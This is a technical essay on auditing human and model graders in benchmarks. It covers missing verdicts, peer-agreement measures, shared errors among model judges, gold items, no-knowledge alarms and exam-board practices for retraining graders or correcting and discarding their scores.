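A program usually extracts the model's verdict from its response, and a bug in that program can look like a fault in the grader. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a grader that appeared to mark 190 answers as correct, ten as retracted and none as incorrect. The program searched each response for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed the error because a small model could not have answered every question correctly. Peer MAE would have flagged this grader as extremely lenient, but changing the grader's instructions would not have fixed the program.

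Sometimes the program can't find a verdict. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses in one of Ayyagari's pilot studies were unreadable, so Ayyagari then required a fixed response format. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), about 3.3% of grading requests returned no score, and the researchers retried them twice.

Missing verdicts can bias a comparison when they are more common for some answers than for others. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) compared several modes of a system that answers questions about medicines. The graders' verdicts were unreadable for 47% to 50% of one mode's answers and 30% to 35% of another's. The first mode scored best when the researchers dropped unreadable verdicts, and the second scored best when the researchers counted those verdicts as failures.

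Bounds show how much missing verdicts could matter. Suppose a grader's verdict is readable for 93% of answers, and 60% of those verdicts are passes. The pass rate would be 55.8% if every missing verdict were a fail and 62.8% if every one were a pass. Another grader's pass rate of 50% would clearly be lower, but a rate of 58% might not be. *AMEL* (2026) applied the same idea to an experiment in which 7.1% of responses were unreadable. The direction of its main result held even in the worst case, but the size of the effect remained uncertain.

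Refusals need to be counted separately from disagreements, because a refusal provides no score to compare. *JudgeSense* (2026) records verdicts, refusals and malformed responses as different outcomes, and compares graders on the items that all of them answered. Refusals can also depend on which provider serves the model. Sachdeva and Boudol found that Kimi K2.5 refused 5 of 70 comments through its developer's service and none through another provider.

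### An audit procedure for a panel of models

1. **Build a fixed anchor set.** The targets for shared answers apply here too: about 100, mostly chosen at random, with at least three people scoring each one on every dimension. Add an empty answer and, where one exists, an official answer as basic checks. Lin's graders gave the empty answers zero every time and the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

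2. **Run every grader on the anchors at least five times.** Use the same instructions, temperature and response format as in the benchmark. Save the full responses, and count refusals and unreadable verdicts separately. With six graders, four dimensions and a separate request for each dimension, 100 anchors require 12,000 requests, or about $50 at the essay audit's average price. Long answers will cost more.

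3. **Compare the graders on each dimension.** For each one, calculate the signed difference from the human scores, the peer MAE, the correlation with the human scores and the variation between runs. Check how often the grader uses each score, because good agreement can hide a scale that isn't working. Models and people can also struggle with different dimensions. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 small open models with people on news summaries. After accounting for severity and summary quality, they found that the models' scores were least predictable on factual consistency and people's on coherence. Agreement between models does not show that they are right, since they may share errors.

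4. **Pin the version.** Choose a dated version instead of a name that always points to the latest one, or use an open model with fixed weights. Record the version, provider, instructions, settings and the program that extracts verdicts. Score at least 20 of the anchors again on a schedule, using the formula above to decide whether 20 are enough.

5. **Audit again after every change.** This includes changes to the rubric, instructions, settings, provider or extraction program, as well as to the model. Compare the new scores with saved scores from the old setup, since the old version may no longer be available. If only the level has moved, calibrate the grader on the anchors. If the order has changed, grade all the benchmark's answers again with the new setup. If most scores have collapsed onto one value, keep the old version or choose another grader.

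## When the other graders are the wrong standard

Peer comparison treats the other graders as the standard. This works if most of them are sound and their errors are largely independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of model graders, traces the idea to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If nine graders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. A grader that repeatedly disagrees with such a majority is probably wrong.

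If nine graders are each right 80% of the time and all make the same errors, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Some questions lead most people into the same mistake. If each grader is right only 40% of the time on such a question, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding graders lowers that figure further.

### A panel that flags its expert

In another invented example, four graders score five answers about statistics for accuracy. Answers 2 and 4 make the common mistake of claiming that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. F, G and H believe the mistaken version, but X, a statistician, gives both answers a 1.

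| Grader | Answer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Peer MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| G | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| H | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| X | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.60 |

Peer MAE averages the gaps between a grader and each peer separately, so X's two low scores also raise the peer MAE of F, G and H. X's own peer MAE is still twice the next highest and almost the same as that of E, the erratic grader in the earlier example. X's correlation with the peers' mean is -0.27. Measuring from the median of the peers' scores, a remedy for outliers, makes X look even worse, with an average distance of 1.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the other graders. Removing X raises Krippendorff's alpha from 0.19 to 0.91, which looks like a successful audit, but it also raises the average score of the two wrong answers from 3.9 to 4.8.

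The scores alone can't show that X is right. If the other three graders were statisticians and X had misunderstood p-values, the table could be the same.

### Two reliable panels with different standards

A whole panel can also be the wrong standard. SummEval has scores from three experts and five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 news summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) correlated one model grader's scores with each panel's average. Across four dimensions, the correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

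The model grader's low correlation with the crowd wasn't due to a weak model. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model's did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. A version of the model 64 times larger than the smallest agreed more with the experts, raising the average correlation from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

An audit of either panel on its own would have found little wrong. The usual check is reliability, which estimates how closely a panel's average would match the average of another panel of the same kind. If $R_1$ is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of $k$ graders is

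$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

For coherence, $R_1$ was 0.56 for a single expert and 0.49 for a single crowdworker, which gives 0.79 for the panel of three experts and 0.83 for the panel of five crowdworkers. Both panel figures are fairly high, but the formula uses only the agreement within a panel, so it can't show whether the panel is measuring something other than what the rubric describes.

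Researchers sometimes correct a low correlation for noise in the human scores by dividing it by $\sqrt{R_k}$. For coherence, this raises the model's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, but its correlation with the crowd only from 0.030 to 0.033, so noise does not explain the low correlation with the crowd.

Narayanan exposed the problem by comparing how much of the variation in scores was explained by the article and how much by the system that wrote the summary. Each article had 16 summaries by different systems. The article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so the crowdworkers were responding to something that all the summaries of an article shared. The system explained about 1%, as expected by chance. For the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. A panel whose scores don't depend on which system wrote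 the answer can't rank systems, however well its members agree. Passing this check doesn't prove that a panel ranks systems for the right reasons.

Narayanan warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work. SummEval had screened them, and they scored only once, while the experts scored twice and could see one another's first scores the second time. The cause of the gap remains unknown, but a halo effect doesn't explain it, because the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores.

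It is also unclear how common such gaps are. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found that only SummEval had suitable scores from two separate panels for the same individual answers. Pooling all eight SummEval graders would probably make the three experts look deviant, as happens to people on a panel where models outnumber them. A team should therefore record which panel each grader belongs to.

### Shared errors among model graders

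Model graders from different companies often learn from similar data, so they can make the same mistakes. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the people's most common label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

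The effective number of independent graders on a panel of $k$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. It was 0.39 for the nine models, which gives 2.2 effective graders. Their majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

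Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most. But difficulty, measured by this disagreement, explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure.

More accurate graders don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with trusted preferences. Each model chose the right response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one model in a pair was wrong, the other was therefore also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of the 8% expected with independent errors. Across six frontier models, pairs from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from the same company.

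Frontier models shared far fewer errors with smaller open models than with each other. Adding five open models to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A team that adds weaker graders to gain independence should check that the panel is still accurate.

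#### Olympiad proofs and human rights cases

When graders share errors, they can agree with one another more than with people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed solutions by inserting errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts and 14 model graders scored the flawed solutions from 0 to 7.

When the models had the marking scheme and a reference solution, the average correlation was 0.64 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the human score. Without them, the figures were 0.44 and 0.39. The guidance increased agreement among the models almost twice as much as it increased their agreement with people. A team that tracked only agreement among models would overestimate how much the guidance helped.

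Unreliable human scores probably don't explain this, because two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.89. But the pattern didn't hold on a larger set of flawed solutions written by Claude Opus 4.6, where the models given the marking scheme matched the intended scores slightly better (0.67) than they matched one another (0.63). The intended scores came from the process that generated the errors, so this result is weaker evidence about agreement with people.

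Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* Three law students and three models scored GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When scoring how comprehensively an analysis covered each legal step, the models agreed with each other more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students). Each model's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

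These figures exaggerate the difference. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most of their scores were near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha. If 0.09 is a rough estimate of one student's reliability, the formula above gives 0.23 for the average of three. Even a perfect grader would then have a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average. On conciseness, the models agreed no better than the students, and both groups ranked the three prompting methods in the same order. The olympiad study is stronger evidence that models share a pattern with one another but not with people.

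#### Ensembles that accept bad answers

Voting also doesn't remove a bias that the graders share. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

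Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right 91% of the time, while one that accepts every comment is right 92.5% of the time.

Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models marked it invalid worked better. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

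Peer comparison would have flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other model. Removing it would have left the panel without its best detector of bad feedback. But it also accepted only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest rate on the panel, so using it as the only grader would have meant rejecting about one valid comment in six.

### When disagreement is legitimate

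In the p-value example, one side is wrong. On other tasks, several scores can be acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of disagreement: real differences in how people interpret a task, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose one option when more than one seems reasonable. Their model connects these sources as

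$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ describes which sets of options people would endorse after careful thought, $E$ describes how lapses change those sets, $F$ describes how people choose one option from a set, and $O$ is the resulting share of each score.

The last step can create disagreement between people who hold the same opinion. Suppose 20% of graders consider only "yes" reasonable, 30% consider only "no" reasonable, and 50% would accept either. If those who accept either choose "yes" 80% of the time, 60% of the panel's verdicts will be "yes". If they choose "yes" 20% of the time, only 30% will be, even though no grader's view of the answer has changed.

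A team can choose the wrong model grader if it uses the usual method of comparing each model with one settled label per item. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models that rated whether text was toxic, this method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several acceptable ratings.

They recommend asking people to mark every option they consider reasonable. An auditor can ask graders to do this for a sample of disputed answers, and count two graders as disagreeing only when they marked no score in common. This won't identify careless graders by itself, because they can mark every option. The model also assumes that lapses are equally common among all graders.

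A good reply to the case for tolerating disagreement is that a benchmark with a defined rubric measures answers against that rubric, so graders have to apply it even if they would have written it differently. In OpenAI's summary project, the rubric capped accuracy at 5 for a summary with one trivial addition, even if a rater thought the addition was harmless. If some raters ignored the cap, a model's score would depend on who graded its summaries. *ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025), a study of annotators who label offensive comments, cites earlier evidence that disagreement depends on whether the instructions invite personal judgment or prescribe a standard.

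The rubric can settle disagreements about cases it clearly covers, but sometimes two careful readers can apply the same wording and reach different scores. An auditor can test for this by asking both graders which part of the rubric supports their score. If only one can point to a relevant rule, the other probably needs correction. If both can, the team should clarify the rubric or accept both scores, and shouldn't count the disagreement against either grader.

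### Telling a coherent minority from noise

A grader with a distinct but coherent view should score similar answers in similar ways, so their disagreements should be easier to predict than a careless grader's. To find inconsistent annotators, Dutta and colleagues showed a small language model ten of an annotator's labels and asked it to predict the rest. They treated the annotator as inconsistent if the predictions had a low F1 score. The test doesn't compare the annotator with anyone else, so someone with unusual political views can pass.

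It and CrowdTruth, the peer-agreement method described earlier, flagged largely different people. Only 16% to 40% of the people on either method's list were on both. Lists made with different language models overlapped by at least 60%, so the choice of model explains only part of the difference.

Removing the inconsistent annotators also made each political group's views easier for a model to predict. This is weak evidence that the test removed the right people, since it kept annotators whose labels were predictable, and a person who calls everything offensive is perfectly predictable. In one dataset, people labelled comments in sets of 20, so the test may have had only ten labels to predict for some of them. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many labels from each person and can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

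An auditor can look for a feature that a grader's disagreements share. Suppose the statistician scores 40 answers, eight of which explain p-values, and differs sharply from the peers on five, all among those eight. If the disagreements were scattered at random, all five would fall there only about once in 12,000 times. The auditor must choose the feature before looking at the disagreements, or confirm it on new answers, because almost any five answers have something in common.

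A second grader with the same pattern of disagreement is further evidence of a coherent view, provided the two haven't discussed their scores. To check for this, the auditor can subtract the rest of the panel's mean score on each answer from the two graders' scores, then correlate the differences across answers. Coherence doesn't show that the minority is right. F, G and H are coherent about p-values, and a grader who has misread the rubric may be just as consistent.

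### Checks that don't rely on the majority

Deciding which graders are right requires evidence from outside the panel. The four checks below depend less on the majority, but each can miss errors that the others catch.

#### Gold items

A gold item is an answer whose score is settled in advance, mixed in with the answers being graded. In the p-value example, if one gold item contained the mistaken definition, F, G and H would score it incorrectly and X would score it correctly. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each model grader's accuracy and find mistakes that several graders share.

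Gold items reveal only the mistakes they test for. If a misconception affects 5% of answers, 20 gold items chosen at random have a 36% chance of missing it. With 60, the chance is about 5%. Teams also tend to choose answers with an obvious score, so a grader can pass every gold item and still score borderline answers badly. A better set includes some answers chosen at random and others written around mistakes an expert would expect.

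The gold scores may themselves be wrong. If the same common mistake makes 10 of 100 gold scores wrong, an expert who avoids it scores 90% and a grader who shares it scores 100%. Taking the gold scores from the panel's majority almost guarantees this problem. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of their trusted labels at random barely changed the measured correlation between graders' errors, but errors caused by a shared misconception aren't random. At least two experts should therefore set each gold score separately and record their reasons, and the team should recheck any item that its strongest graders keep failing.

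Graders may also recognise gold items because they appear repeatedly, look unusually clear-cut or are known to colleagues. A careless person can then concentrate on those items and rush the rest. A model grader may have seen a public item and its score during training. Gold items are harder to spot if they are drawn from the benchmark's own answers and replaced regularly.

#### Expert review of disputed answers

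Sending disputed answers to an expert makes good use of the expert's time, and in the p-value example it would show that X was right. But it works there only because X was on the panel. If F, G and H had graded alone, each would have given answer 2 a 5, and nobody would have reviewed it.

In Kohli's results, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. The majority was wrong on about 280 items, so an expert who reviewed only the disputed items would have missed about a tenth of the majority's errors. That share can be much larger with a smaller panel of closely related models. If two graders were like the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested, each would share about 60% of its errors with the other, and the expert would not see them.

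The remedy is to have an expert also review a random sample of the answers on which all the graders agreed. If the expert reviews 100 of them and finds no errors, the true error rate among agreed answers is probably below 3%.

Experts can also influence one another. On SummEval, Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see their colleagues' scores. They may have corrected mistakes or deferred to one another, and we can't tell which from the higher figure. Reviewers should score an answer before they see anyone else's score, and they shouldn't know how many graders took each side.

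#### Consistency with earlier scores

An auditor can have a grader score the same answer twice, with a delay in between, and compare the two scores. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this check for people who choose the better of two responses. In its model, an annotator either pays attention or chooses at random. Comparing annotators with an expert works poorly when careful people often prefer different responses.

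A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that annotators who are paying attention agree with the expert on 70% of pairs and always repeat their own choices, and that they guess at random when they aren't paying attention. An annotator who pays attention 90% of the time will agree with the expert on 68% of pairs, and one who pays attention half the time will agree on 60%. When they judge the same pairs twice, the first will repeat about 90% of their choices and the second about 62%. The gap between the two annotators is more than three times as large for repeated choices as for agreement with the expert, so an auditor who uses repeated pairs needs far fewer comparisons to tell them apart.

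This check misses any mistake that a grader makes every time. F, G and H would each give answer 2 the same score again and pass easily. People may also remember their first score, which makes them look more consistent than they are. For a model grader, the check amounts to the repeated runs described earlier, which don't reveal stable biases.

#### No-knowledge alarms

Disagreement can sometimes prove that a grader is failing, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts on 30 of 100 answers, one of them is wrong each time. Together they made at least 30 errors, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate.

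*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to any number of categories. The team states how accurate every grader must be in each category. A program then checks, for every possible count of correct answers per category, whether all the graders could meet that requirement. If no count allows it, at least one grader has failed. The alarm does not assume that errors are independent or that most graders are sound.

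Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers who built that benchmark. Each verdict was a win for the first model, a win for the second, or a tie. GPT-4 chose the second model 10 times. The researchers chose the first model 4 times and a tie 3 times. If each grader was right on at least 70% of the cases in every category, GPT-4's verdicts allow at most 14 true wins for the second model, and the researchers' verdicts allow at most 5 true wins for the first model and 4 true ties. These limits add up to only 23 of the 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must have been right on less than 70% of the cases in some category.

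The paper claims that the alarm also goes off at a requirement of just over 50%, but its own counts contradict this. The two graders agreed on a win for the first model in three comparisons and on a tie in three others. If they were right on those six and the second model won the other 19, GPT-4 would be right on 10 of the 19 and the researchers on 18, so both would pass. The method's logic is still valid, but the demonstration needs a stricter requirement.

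The alarm can't identify which grader has failed. In the p-value example, it could show that X and F can't both be accurate, but not that F is wrong. It also can't detect graders that agree on a wrong verdict, so F, G and H would never set it off by themselves. And because it treats each answer as having one correct verdict, two graders with equally defensible views could trigger it.

Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a doubtful answer key as one more grader, which lets a team test its gold items. If the alarm goes off only after the team adds the gold scores, either those scores or the graders are wrong, and someone qualified has to read the answers to find out which.

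## Retraining graders, correcting scores or discarding them

After flagging a grader, a team has to decide separately whether the grader should continue and what to do with the scores they have already given. A grader who misread a rule may do good work after a short conversation, but the team still has to discard the scores based on the misreading. Even if a strict grader leaves the project, the team can correct and keep their scores.

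Whether to retrain a grader, and whether to correct or discard the scores, depends on why the scores diverged, so someone has to read the answers first. England's school exam boards work this way on a large scale. Ofqual, the exams regulator, interviewed them for *Quality of Marking* (2014) and found that many compared each examiner's average and spread of marks with everyone else's, but used the results only to choose whose marking to review.

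### Reviewing the disputed answers

The reviewer should know the rubric well and score the answers before seeing anyone else's scores. Ofqual noted in *Exam marking* (2018) that team leaders are more likely to agree with an examiner's marks when they can see them. The team should also hide which models wrote the answers.

A useful sample might contain the 20 answers on which the grader and its peers differ most, plus 20 chosen at random from the rest of the grader's work. The disputed answers are most likely to reveal the cause, but the error rate among them overstates how often the grader is wrong, because the team picked them for their large gaps. The random answers give a fairer but rough estimate. If the reviewer finds no errors among them, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Shuffling all 40 makes it harder for the reviewer to guess which answers are in dispute.

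Exam boards are less systematic about this. OCR always considered 20 scripts when doubts about an examiner remained, but most boards had no formal rule on the number. Some also let examiners help choose which scripts they sent for checking. A benchmark team already has all the scores, so it can draw the sample itself.

If the reviewer's scores mostly match the flagged grader's, the team should investigate the peers instead. A second reviewer is worthwhile when the outcome would remove a grader or change many scores, since one reviewer can misread the rubric too. The team should also ask the grader to explain several scores before revealing the reviewer's scores. Otherwise the grader may just agree with the reviewer, and the team won't learn how the grader read the rubric.

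### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Finding | Likely cause | The grader | Existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree too, or both sides can cite the rubric | Ambiguous rubric | No action | Clarify the rubric and have everyone rescore the affected dimension |
| Errors involve one rule or dimension | Misunderstanding | Retrain, then test on new answers | Regrade the answers that the rule affects |
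| The gap is about the same on every answer | Stable severity | Usually no action | Correct by the size of the gap |
| Errors follow no pattern, or the grader spent too little time | Carelessness | Stop, or change the working conditions and test again | Discard and regrade |
| The reviewer agrees with the grader | The peers are wrong | Keep, and retrain the peers | Keep the grader's scores and regrade the peers' |

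An ambiguous rubric takes the least work to fix before grading begins. Senior examiners meet before the main marking starts, mark real student answers, and amend the mark scheme if they find a problem. A benchmark team can do the same with a pilot set. If the team clarifies the rubric halfway through grading, graders who weren't flagged will also have to rescore, because they may have interpreted the rubric differently.

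Exam boards correct consistent severity or generosity by scaling. If an examiner is consistently two marks too generous, the board subtracts two marks from every script that examiner marked. Boards usually didn't tell examiners how they had done on their first sample of marking, because a generous examiner who found out would probably become stricter, and no single correction would then fit all of their scripts.

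A benchmark team faces the same choice. It can leave a strict grader alone and correct all of the grader's scores at the end, or retrain the grader immediately and estimate separate corrections for the scores given before and after retraining. Separate corrections are less precise. Splitting 100 shared answers into two groups of 50 raises the margin of error calculated earlier from about 0.18 points to 0.25 for each correction.

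Boards scale marks only when the examiner is consistent and within the permitted tolerance, which is at most 6% at many boards. D's accuracy scores in the five-grader example are one point low, which is a quarter of the scale, so a board would probably stop D from grading instead. A benchmark team can reasonably still correct D's scores, because D ranks the answers as A does. But a gap that large often comes from misreading the rubric, so the team should ask D about it first.

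### How much retraining helps

*DREAM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how realistic deepfake videos look, retrained graders on an unusually large scale. It recruited 3,500 people, most of whom had never heard of deepfakes. Each person attended a short lecture and scored 40 videos from 1 to 5. Five were hidden gold items, either real videos that deserved a 5 or very unconvincing fakes that deserved a 1.

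Anyone whose score on a gold video was off by more than one point had their whole session rejected. They had to attend the lecture again and regrade every video, repeating this until they passed. In total, 1,547 people (44.2%) had to regrade.

If every grader had an 11% chance of a large error on each gold video, 44% would fail at least one of the five, so this failure rate doesn't mean nearly half of them were careless. The rule is good at catching people who choose scores at random, since they would pass all five only about 1% of the time. But because the gold videos were all extreme cases, someone who gave only 2s and 4s could pass.

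Unlimited attempts also weaken a test. A grader with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A team should therefore limit attempts and use different gold items each time.

Scores for the same video varied less after the regrading. Peng and colleagues modelled the variance of a video's scores as

$$\sigma^2 = a(m-1)(5-m)$$

where $m$ is the video's average score and $a$ is a constant estimated from the data. The constant fell from 0.25 to 0.18. For a video with an average of 3, this lowers the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.85 points. The second lecture may have caused the improvement, but people had also seen the videos before, and the rule kept rejecting sessions until the gold scores were right. Without a group that regraded without retraining, it's impossible to separate these effects.

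Peng and colleagues measured the change immediately, so their result doesn't show that the effect of retraining lasts. Ofqual's documents also give no figures for how retrained examiners performed later. In the summer 2012 exams, five boards gave 2% of examiners the lowest of five ratings and did not invite them to mark the same unit again. Another 4% received the second-lowest rating and might return after successful retraining. But boards with enough examiners more often dropped people who needed training.

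A team should therefore treat a retrained grader like a new one. Some exam boards increase the share of pre-marked scripts at the start of marking or for particular examiners, and two required examiners to pass a test each day before marking. A benchmark team could double the share of gold items in a retrained grader's next 100 answers and check again in a later round. As calculated earlier, detecting even a large improvement takes about 110 shared answers before and after retraining, so a good result on ten answers is weak evidence.

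### Stopping graders and replacing their scores

When examiners mark on screen, most boards monitor them with seeds, which are gold items mixed into their normal work. Senior examiners agree a mark and a tolerance for each seed. An eight-mark answer might have a tolerance of one mark either way, while a one-mark answer would probably have none. In 2013, about one in 20 of the scripts or questions an examiner marked was a seed.

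Under the procedure Ofqual described in 2018, an examiner whose mark on a seed is out of tolerance has to stop marking that question until a team leader has reviewed their work and given feedback, but can continue with other questions. If this keeps happening, the board can permanently stop them from marking the question. According to Tes, an education magazine, the board then has their earlier marking of that question redone.

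WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* describes a similar process at one exam board. Examiners mark eight seeds for each question before they start, and the board may exclude an examiner from some questions but not others. In grader audits, the equivalent is setting a separate disagreement limit for each rubric dimension. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), hidden seeds are still the main check when marking is done on screen, and boards may pause, retrain and recheck an examiner who fails them.

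Longer answers leave more room for legitimate disagreement, so boards sometimes have two examiners mark them independently. If the marks differ by more than the tolerance, AQA, another board, has a senior examiner decide the correct mark. The boards don't just average the two marks, which would keep half of any error.

Exam boards have an advantage over most benchmarks because a principal examiner has the authority to set the standard, so an examiner doesn't fail merely for differing from colleagues. The boards' seeds can still have the weaknesses of any gold item. A benchmark team that copies the procedure should first decide who has the authority to set its standard.

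Benchmark teams have used smaller versions of these checks. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had 64 people judge feedback that models had written about short stories. Each annotator completed a tutorial and passed a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After every batch, the researchers looked at how much each annotator agreed with the others and how long they spent on each story, then checked by hand the work of anyone whose results were unusual.

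If someone failed, the researchers removed that person's annotations and had other people redo them. This affected about 360 responses, roughly 6% of the total. Each of the 1,920 pieces of feedback therefore still had three annotations. PhyGround's removals, by contrast, left 169 videos without a second grader.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decided batch by batch whether to redo the labels for *MultiWorldBench*. The benchmark tests whether video models can simulate a Minecraft world consistently for two players. After 30 practice trials, annotators compared pairs of videos, and the researchers inspected a random 20% of each completed batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the entire batch independently.

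This check is unreliable for small batches. If ten of a batch's 50 labels were wrong, the researchers would inspect ten labels and have only about a 65% chance of finding the two or more errors they need. The inspectors also checked whether the evidence supported the annotator's choice instead of choosing for themselves, so by Ofqual's reasoning they probably missed some errors. The relabelling avoids that problem because the second annotator works independently.

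### How far back to invalidate

The cause of a grader's errors determines which earlier scores are suspect. If a grader misread a rule from the start, the team should regrade every answer the rule affects but can keep the grader's scores on other dimensions. If a grader never opened the answers, none of their scores are usable. If a program incorrectly extracted a model grader's verdicts, the team can extract them again from the saved responses.

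In the five-grader example, E's clarity scores all match A's. The team should keep those scores if the review finds that E misread the accuracy scale, but discard them along with the accuracy scores if E didn't read the answers. Agreement on clarity isn't good evidence that E read carefully, because 18 of the panel's 25 clarity scores are 4s.

The start of carelessness is harder to date, because a careless grader can pass a gold item by luck. The team should therefore discard more than the scores since the last pass. Suppose that a guess has a 40% chance of being within tolerance and that every twentieth answer is a gold item. A guessing grader would pass four gold items in a row only 2.6% of the time. If the grader passed four and then failed one, the guessing probably began after the first of those four, so the team should discard roughly the last 80 answers.

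Exam boards often go further. In the 2014 account, a board that judged an examiner's marking aberrant stopped the examiner from marking and had all of their scripts for that exam re-marked. Pearson (2014), which runs the Edexcel board, said a large change to one student's mark could lead it to review other students marked by the same examiner. Regulation also supports looking beyond the error first noticed. *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)*, which sets rules for technical qualifications, requires an awarding body to correct the effect of a failure, or mitigate it as far as possible, and to make sure it doesn't recur.

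Full regrading is expensive, so a team can review a random sample from each earlier session, starting with the most recent, until the samples no longer contain errors. Dividing the work into short sessions makes this easier. DREAM's sessions were small enough to reject in full, so its researchers didn't have to work out when a person's attention had lapsed.

### What the choice does to the results

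In the example, the team has several defensible ways to treat D, who is strict about accuracy, and E, who scores it erratically.

| Treatment | Mean accuracy score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 3.40 | 0.30 |
| Remove E | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Remove D and E | 3.60 | 0.88 |
| Remove E and add one point to D's scores | 3.60 | 0.91 |

Removing E barely changes the overall mean but changes the scores of individual answers a lot. If one model had written answers 1, 3 and 5 and another had written answers 2 and 4, removing E would widen the gap between the models from 1.17 to 1.83 points. A team that checked only the overall mean would miss this change.

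The last two means are equal because the one-point correction is the difference between D's average and the average of A, B and C, so it gives D the same average as its peers. Correcting D keeps its information about which answers are better, but uses the peers' standard for how high the scores should be.

If D had applied the rubric correctly and the others were too generous, the team should instead subtract one point from every score that A, B and C gave. The mean would then be 2.60, and alpha would still be 0.91. Because alpha is the same either way, the team has to use the blind review to decide which standard is right, preferably with gold items that cover the whole scale.

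#### Bias from missing scores

Discarding scores without replacing them can bias the results even if every discarded score was bad. Suppose a model's 100 answers include 80 easy ones that deserve an average of 4.2 and 20 hard ones that deserve an average of 2.5. The correct overall mean is 3.86. If a careless grader was the only person to score 10 of the hard answers, and the team drops those answers, the mean rises to 4.01.

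The same thing happens if a removed grader scored mostly one model's answers. Regrading solves both problems. If the team can't regrade, it should at least compare the models only on questions for which every model still has a usable score.

Excluding graders can also remove a viewpoint, for example if a medical panel loses its only pharmacists. The team should check whether the excluded graders share a profession, language or background before concluding that they were careless.

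#### Agreement produced by selection

Alpha rises with every treatment in the example, but higher agreement after exclusions doesn't prove that the remaining scores are better. Suppose three equally careful graders score each answer, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Any two graders' scores for the same answer would differ by 1.0 point on average. If the team kept only the two closest scores for each answer, the average difference would fall to 0.4 points, although nobody had graded badly.

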